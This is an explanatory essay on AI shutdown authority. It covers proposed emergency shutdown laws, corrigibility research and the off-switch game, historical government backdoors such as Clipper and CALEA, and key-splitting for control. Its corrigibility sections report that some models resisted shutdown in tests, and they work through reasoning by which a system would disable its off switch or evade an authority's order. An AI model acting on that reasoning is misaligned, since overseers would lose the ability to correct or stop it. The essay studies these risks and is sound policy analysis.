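| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Challenge | The secretary can reconsider, then a federal appeals court can review; the order stays in force meanwhile | A court can review the order, which stays in force unless the court suspends it |
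| Proof that the switch works | Audits and inspections to verify compliance | Developers demonstrate a shutdown, and independent organisations test it regularly |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk |

California's trigger would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to predict a catastrophe and could be wrong. The other rules would limit the harm from a mistake. For example, if disabling a model's web access would remove the threat, officials couldn't shut down the whole model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

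A model could satisfy the federal trigger merely by hiding its actions from a monitor, so the two schemes differ less than they first appear to. Officials could then act before any deaths, but they would first have to establish that the model hid its actions. Under either scheme, they would depend heavily on the company's logs.

Shutdown demonstrations are the best answer to Thierer's worry about compliance that exists only on paper. A developer could move customers to a backup, stop every copy of a model, and have an outside organisation time the shutdown and search for copies still running. A ten-minute exercise once a year would interrupt the service for about 0.002 percent of the year. It would also show whether the backup worked and whether the cloud partners responded.

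From 7 December, state legislators could introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. Whether officials can be trusted with that authority is a separate question from whether the switch works.

### Could a system prevent its own shutdown?

The outside organisations in California's proposal would also test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

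A system could disable its off switch without having anything like a fear of death. Suppose programmers build a system that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score, and award it 100 points for finishing a task. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, leaving the switch alone is worth 70 points on average and disabling it is worth 100, so the system will disable it.

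Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in "Corrigibility" (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goal would normally give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system must not deceive or manipulate its makers. It should repair its safety controls or report that they are broken, and any new system it builds should be corrigible too.

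An obvious solution is to award points for shutting down, but it is hard to choose how many. If finishing the task earned 100 points and shutting down earned 150, the system would do better to provoke someone into pressing the switch. If both earned exactly 100, it would gain nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. But it would also gain nothing by keeping the switch working, and if maintenance lost it even one point, it would do better to let the switch fail. It would also have no reason to put a switch in the programs it writes.

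Soares and colleagues examined more careful versions of this idea and found none that met all their requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved, in "The Shutdown Problem" (2024), that agents satisfying some reasonable-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, and that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. His work shows that good intentions and a sensible scoring rule are not enough, though the problem may still be solvable, because engineers might build agents that violate one of his conditions.

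### The off-switch game

In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed making the system uncertain about what the human wants, instead of awarding it points for a shutdown. The system's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, and it treats the human's use of the switch as evidence of what that is.

The system is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the system knows only how likely each possible value is. It has three options:

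- It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the system off. A human who judges correctly allows the action only if *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

For every value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so deferring is never worse than the other options. It is better than both whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

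Suppose an AI system is considering an action that has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the system instead defers to a human who allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The off switch is therefore worth 4 points to the system, which gives it a reason to keep the switch working.

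Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and contributes 8 − 8*e*, while a bad action goes ahead with probability *e* and contributes −4*e*. Deferring is worth 8 − 12*e* in total, which is more than the 4 from acting without asking only if *e* is below one third. At an error rate of 25 percent, deferring is worth 5, so the system should still ask. At 50 percent, deferring is worth 2, and the system does better for the human by ignoring the switch.

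### What the game leaves out

The incentive to defer weakens as the system becomes more confident. Suppose it learns enough to reduce the chance of a bad action from 20 percent to 2 percent. Acting is now worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 4 percent of the time. A highly capable system might reasonably conclude that its operators make more mistakes than that. Little is lost if its confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the system is overconfident.

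Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018) shows that a system can lose its reason to obey if programmers make a mistake in describing what the human might want. For example, they might leave out the possibility that the human cares about privacy. If the human then presses the switch to stop a leak of personal data, the system can explain this only as human error, so it may keep running. The off switch would then fail because of the kind of programming mistake it was meant to guard against.

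The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. An agent repairing a server may know that an alarming command is harmless, while its operator sees only the command and would stop the agent. "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (2024), by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, found that when an agent has private information like this, the best strategy can include avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less.

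Another problem for regulators is that the game has only one human. If Maria wants her agent to continue and a public authority orders it to stop, an agent designed to serve her interests might help her evade the order. Its designers would have to decide in advance whose instruction it should follow, and it would need to be able to tell a real order from a forged one.

Finally, the game describes a system that calculates the expected value of each option. Developers don't build current models that way, so the mathematics can't prove that a particular model will defer. It is more useful as a guide to what developers should aim for, and as a warning against training a system to pursue a fixed goal with complete confidence.

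Carey recommends designs in which obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small component that engineers can verify, instead of on the system's whole understanding of human wishes. A developer could run the switch on a separate machine that controls the model's power and network connections, and give the model no password for that machine. Like the payment program that rejects large transfers, this switch works whatever the model computes. But it can't stop a copy that is already on an outside computer, so the same machine should also limit how much data the model can send out.

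## What does built-in access for authorities cost, and who should hold it?

A switch that lets officials stop an AI model would also work for anyone who stole access to the switch, and for a later government with different aims. Engineers have argued about both problems since the 1990s, when governments began asking for built-in access to telephone calls and internet traffic. Critics call such access a backdoor, a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

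### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The chip was meant to give the public strong encryption while letting police with a court order listen in. The government planned to split a copy of each chip's unique secret key into two halves, each useless alone, and keep one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury Department.

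For each call, the two phones set up a new session key. The chip then sent a 128-bit block containing that session key (encrypted with the chip's own key), the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Police who recorded the call could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's key, and recover the session key. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the checksum was correct, to stop users from leaving the block out.

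In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 blocks of random digits passes. Finding a block that passed took about 42 minutes on average on a prototype device. The user then had the NSA's strong encryption, while police who opened the block would find nonsense. An NSA official replied that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps had simpler ways to do it, which was true but did not support the case for the chip. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

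Blaze's discovery doesn't show that every built-in control will fail. He did not steal a key or listen to anyone's calls, and the designers could have fixed the fault by using a longer checksum. With 64 bits, the same search at the same speed would take about 22 billion years. The secrecy around Clipper is more relevant to AI. The NSA kept the cipher classified, so few outsiders could examine the system before the government adopted it.

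Clipper also failed because customers could get encryption without a government key. Buyers of frontier AI chips have far fewer alternatives, so they would find it harder to avoid a control built into those chips, even if it contained a mistake.

### Wiretaps by design

Congress took a different approach in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. The law required telephone companies to build networks that let them isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police with legal authority. Police could not dictate the design, and a company employee had to activate each tap at the company's switches. Companies did not have to decrypt messages if they didn't hold the keys. In 2005 regulators extended the law to broadband and many internet phone services.

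American police have relied on CALEA for three decades, so a law requiring access can work when a few companies carry most of the traffic. But intruders can use that access too. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They installed software that activated wiretapping functions in the network's Ericsson switches and hid the taps from the company.

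The internet's engineers had warned about this kind of risk. In August 1996 the leaders of the IETF, the internet's standards body, published RFC 1984, which opposed government limits on encryption. They argued that stores of other people's keys would create new weak points for attackers. In RFC 2804 (2000), the IETF declined to include wiretapping requirements in its standards, partly because laws differ between countries and partly because a tap makes a system more complicated and harder to secure. It took no moral position on wiretapping, but recommended that anyone who built a mechanism for it publish the design so that others could look for flaws.

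The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) kept wiretapping out of the internet's common standards, but network equipment makers could still build it into their products. Cisco published its own design for doing so in 2004. If an AI developer refused to build in access for authorities, a chipmaker or cloud company might similarly provide it instead.

In October 2024, news organizations reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telephone companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in November that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

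The intrusion is good evidence that a system for authorised access attracts spies, but weaker evidence that CALEA caused the break-in. The hackers seem to have relied largely on ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and in one case a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers. They could have stolen call records even if CALEA had never existed, though probably not a list of wiretaps.

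An AI control could give an intruder much less than a wiretapping system does, or much more.

| What the intruder takes over | What the intruder could do | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A wiretapping system | Listen to calls and learn whom police are watching | Perhaps never |
| A server that checks chips' locations | Learn roughly where chips are, or lie about it | Perhaps not, but the harm is limited |
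| Detailed logs of what chips compute | Learn what a company is building or what its customers ask | Perhaps never |
| A remote off switch | Stop many chips or models at once | Immediately |
| The key that signs a chip's built-in software | Install almost any change, including a new off switch | Perhaps only when the intruder used it |

Stopping a model reveals no secrets, and the owner can usually restart it. But an enemy could stop thousands of data centres on the day it started a war, for example by stealing a master switch. That is a good reason not to have a single switch for every company's models. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (*Washington Examiner*, 2026) argues that a kill switch would cause a catastrophe rather than prevent one.

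### Nvidia and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that members of Congress wanted exported chips to report their location, and claimed that American experts considered it mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

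Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, rejected both backdoors and kill switches, and cited Clipper as a warning. He argued that a permanent off switch outside the owner's control would help hackers. He considered a phone's remote-wipe feature different because the owner chooses to use it.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese companies would hesitate to buy chips that Washington could disable. Reber's argument is still strong against a remote off switch, but much weaker against location checks. Supporters of such checks can reply that verification need not give anyone remote control. In the method described earlier, the server only times the chip's signed reply and has no command for stopping the chip.

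China could answer that the real risk is in the chip's firmware. Nvidia signs the firmware its chips accept, and the American government could try to make the company sign an update containing an off switch. Location checks add little to this risk, which exists without them. An owner could avoid the risk by refusing updates, but could then also refuse a location check that arrives in an update.

In September 2026 Nvidia announced Sentry, a product that does stop AI agents. It runs on a separate processor and can quarantine a misbehaving agent within milliseconds, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says that the operator's own policies determine what Sentry blocks. This fits what Reber said in 2025, because the switch belongs to whoever runs the data centre. A public authority could use it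 only by giving the operator an order.

### The first shutdown order

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. Public worry about AI does give lawmakers some support. In a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

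*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a June 2026 Commerce Department order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two Anthropic models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone within hours. A company that knew more about its users could have blocked only foreign nationals, but it would also have held more information that a government could demand.

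Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the letter relied partly on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services, and that the department had not previously treated access to a model as an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5, in a way that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow method that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

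People who fear abuse by the government in power point out that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and that the company was fighting the label in court. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. CEPA, a think tank, objects that officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever someone finds a vulnerability.

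Supporters of regulation objected too. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who has backed every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, calls export controls the fastest and least accountable tool the government had. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis is more cautious. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate reaction, but he rejects the idea that it was a deliberate kill switch against Europe.

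Outsiders can't tell from the public record which account is right. That is a strong argument for published criteria for emergency orders, because without them an honest order looks the same as a vindictive one.

### Three other political objections

Some countries object to depending on a foreign government's decisions. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), written from India, reports that a model that businesses around the world had built their work on disappeared overnight. If those businesses switch to local models or Chinese open-weight ones in response, using the power will have weakened it, because Washington will have less to switch off next time.

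People worried about surveillance expect officials to find new uses for any equipment already in place. In 2007, four years after London's congestion charge began, the Home Secretary let counter-terrorism police use data from its cameras in real time. CALEA likewise applied first to telephone companies and later to broadband providers. A system that logs large training runs could later log what customers ask a model, which would reveal far more about their private lives.

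A third worry is that controls will protect the biggest companies from competition. Reason argues that years of approvals and paperwork held back America's commercial drone industry, and fears the same for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid some of this harm, since it covers only models that already bring in large revenues.

How the June order ended is better evidence for this worry. After two weeks, the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, the second suspended model. Mondaq reports that on the same day, another developer released its new models at first only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in private negotiations to coordinate with the government on future models. A start-up with no contacts in Washington would have trouble getting similar terms, or early access to the best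 models.

These objections apply to unrestrained power, not to all power. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls governing ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without governing ability "institutional impotence". The second term would describe a government that had excellent safeguards but no way to stop a dangerous model.

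### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the strongest alternative in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think limiting who has powerful AI is unworkable, because knowledge spreads and matching a given capability keeps getting cheaper.

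They also think such limits would do harm by giving a few approved companies more power and defenders less access to AI. In their view, a society that relied on keeping AI away from attackers would be poorly prepared when one of them got it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen defences where the harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links. Software companies can use AI to find flaws before criminals do. Governments can collect reports of incidents and hire people who understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting who may have AI at all, but their proposals don't rule out an off switch for a particular system.

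The Hugging Face incident gives them some support, because the company had already cancelled the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI asked it to. But the agents had got in before the company acted, and some harms leave no time to recover.

People who fear those harms often cite an engineered virus. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. If the number of infections doubles every week, it grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Better ventilation and stocks of masks would help against almost any airborne virus, but they have to be in place beforehand. In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also dispute the slow timetable. They think AI could become far more capable than people within years.

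Whether a gatekeeper is justified depends mainly on how much warning society will get. If harmful uses spread gradually, people can learn from early cases, and building defences will usually be better than relying on a gatekeeper. If the first serious case could kill millions, somebody has to be able to prevent it. The two approaches can also be combined, because keeping a model private for a few months gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses it could be used to exploit. A permanent restriction is harder to justify, since falling training costs make it less effective every year while the gatekeeper keeps its power.

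### Orders and switches

A government can have the power to stop AI without operating the switch itself. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people can interrupt an AI system at several levels, including its chips, network connections and software, and that different companies often control different levels. A company might stop one criminal customer just by blocking an internet address, but stopping an escaped agent might require several companies to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would work, and to know in advance whom to contact.

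The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the companies. The secretary of Homeland Security would order their use after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Broadband Breakfast reports. A hacker who broke into Homeland Security could forge an order, but a company could detect the forgery by calling to confirm it. That check would be lost if the government ran the switch itself, because a hacker who broke in could use it without going through the company.

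Controls inside chips, such as offline licences or the FlexHEG guarantee processor, require someone to hold the key that signs instructions. Whoever holds it could have enormous power, but cryptography makes it possible to divide the key among several parties.

### Splitting a key

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random curve that has a height of 7 at *x* = 0, such as

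*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

It gives the five people the curve's heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so any three people can work out its height at zero. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two people can't do this, because many such curves pass through their two points. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so that two people can learn nothing about the key from their shares.

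Newer methods let three people sign an instruction together without ever assembling the whole key, so no single computer holds something worth stealing.

The table compares ways of dividing a key. It assumes that each holder has an 80 percent chance of being reachable within 15 minutes and a 5 percent chance each year of having their share stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Who can act | Who can block | Chance of reaching enough holders | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough shares |
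|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | The only holder | The only holder | 80% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 (as with Clipper) | Both together | Either one | 64% | 0.25% |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | 94% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | All five | Any one | 33% | Almost zero |

A 3-of-5 key is easier to use in an emergency and harder to steal than Clipper's arrangement. It still works if two holders die, lose their shares or refuse to cooperate.

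Any three holders can collude, so their independence matters more than their number. Two different departments held the halves of each Clipper key, but both answered to the president. If three of the five holders worked for one government, that government would effectively have the whole key. If the United States and China held two shares each and a neutral body held the fifth, neither country could act alone. But the neutral body would decide every dispute between them, and both would have good reason to pressure it.

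The effect of blocking depends on what the key does. If chips run until they receive a signed order to stop, three holders who refuse to sign keep them running. If chips need a signed licence to continue, the same three could shut down a country's data centres by refusing to sign.

If the chance of reaching enough holders in an emergency is 94 percent, about one attempt in 17 will fail. When enough holders are reached, they still have to understand the evidence and agree. Licences are even slower. If 30-day licences expire at different times, chips will run for another 15 days on average after the holders decide not to renew the licences.

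One solution is to let any one holder order a 24-hour pause but require three to extend it. A pause ordered on a false alarm would then last only one day. To prevent a hostile holder from ordering one pause after another, the rules could suspend that holder's right to order pauses until three others restored it.

The internet has long required at least three of seven trusted people to attend a ceremony before anyone can use the master key that protects domain names from forgery. In February 2020, a failed safe lock delayed the ceremony by several days. The delay did no harm because the organisers schedule the work well in advance, but an emergency AI shutdown would need backups that people had practised using.

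Chandra and colleagues propose letting the people an AI agent affects, rather than officials, decide whether it receives a licence to compute. Supporters and objectors contribute units of a special currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. In their example, five supporters give 4 units each, for a strength of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector gives 36 units, for a strength of 36. The agent runs, even though the objector gave more than all the supporters combined.

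This favours broad support over wealth, but it needs a reliable way to check that each voter is a different person. Chandra and colleagues would have a fixed safety limit override the vote for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Their main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it.

### Limiting what the power can do

Publishing the design of a control, as the IETF recommended for wiretaps, lets outsiders find faults before the control is built into millions of chips. Publication can't prove that a particular chip matches the design. A buyer could cut open a random sample of chips to check, but might still miss a small change to the circuits.

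Designers can also limit what a check reveals, so that someone who broke into the system would find little worth stealing. A location server could report to officials only that a chip is within the permitted distance, not where it is. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations without revealing the total.

The weakness is that whoever controls a programmable chip's rules can change what it must prove. A chip that can prove a training run was small enough could also be required to prove that the training data contained no banned political books. Requiring several independent keyholders to approve any new rule would make this harder.

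Court review restrains officials but doesn't stop thieves. The hacking group Salt Typhoon, for example, learned about wiretaps that judges had approved. Splitting a key among several holders makes theft harder, but it doesn't restrain a government that can command all of them. A powerful control therefore needs both court review and split keys.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting frontier models. The Atlantic Council also prefers legislation, because a later administration can easily undo executive measures. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism.

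The law could let an emergency order take effect immediately, without a judge's prior approval, and expire after 72 hours unless a court extended it. In June, the government would then have had to give a court its reasons and defend its evidence by Monday evening. Instead, Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days without a public process. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so Anthropic might still have lost, but the court could have asked whether a narrower order would be enough.
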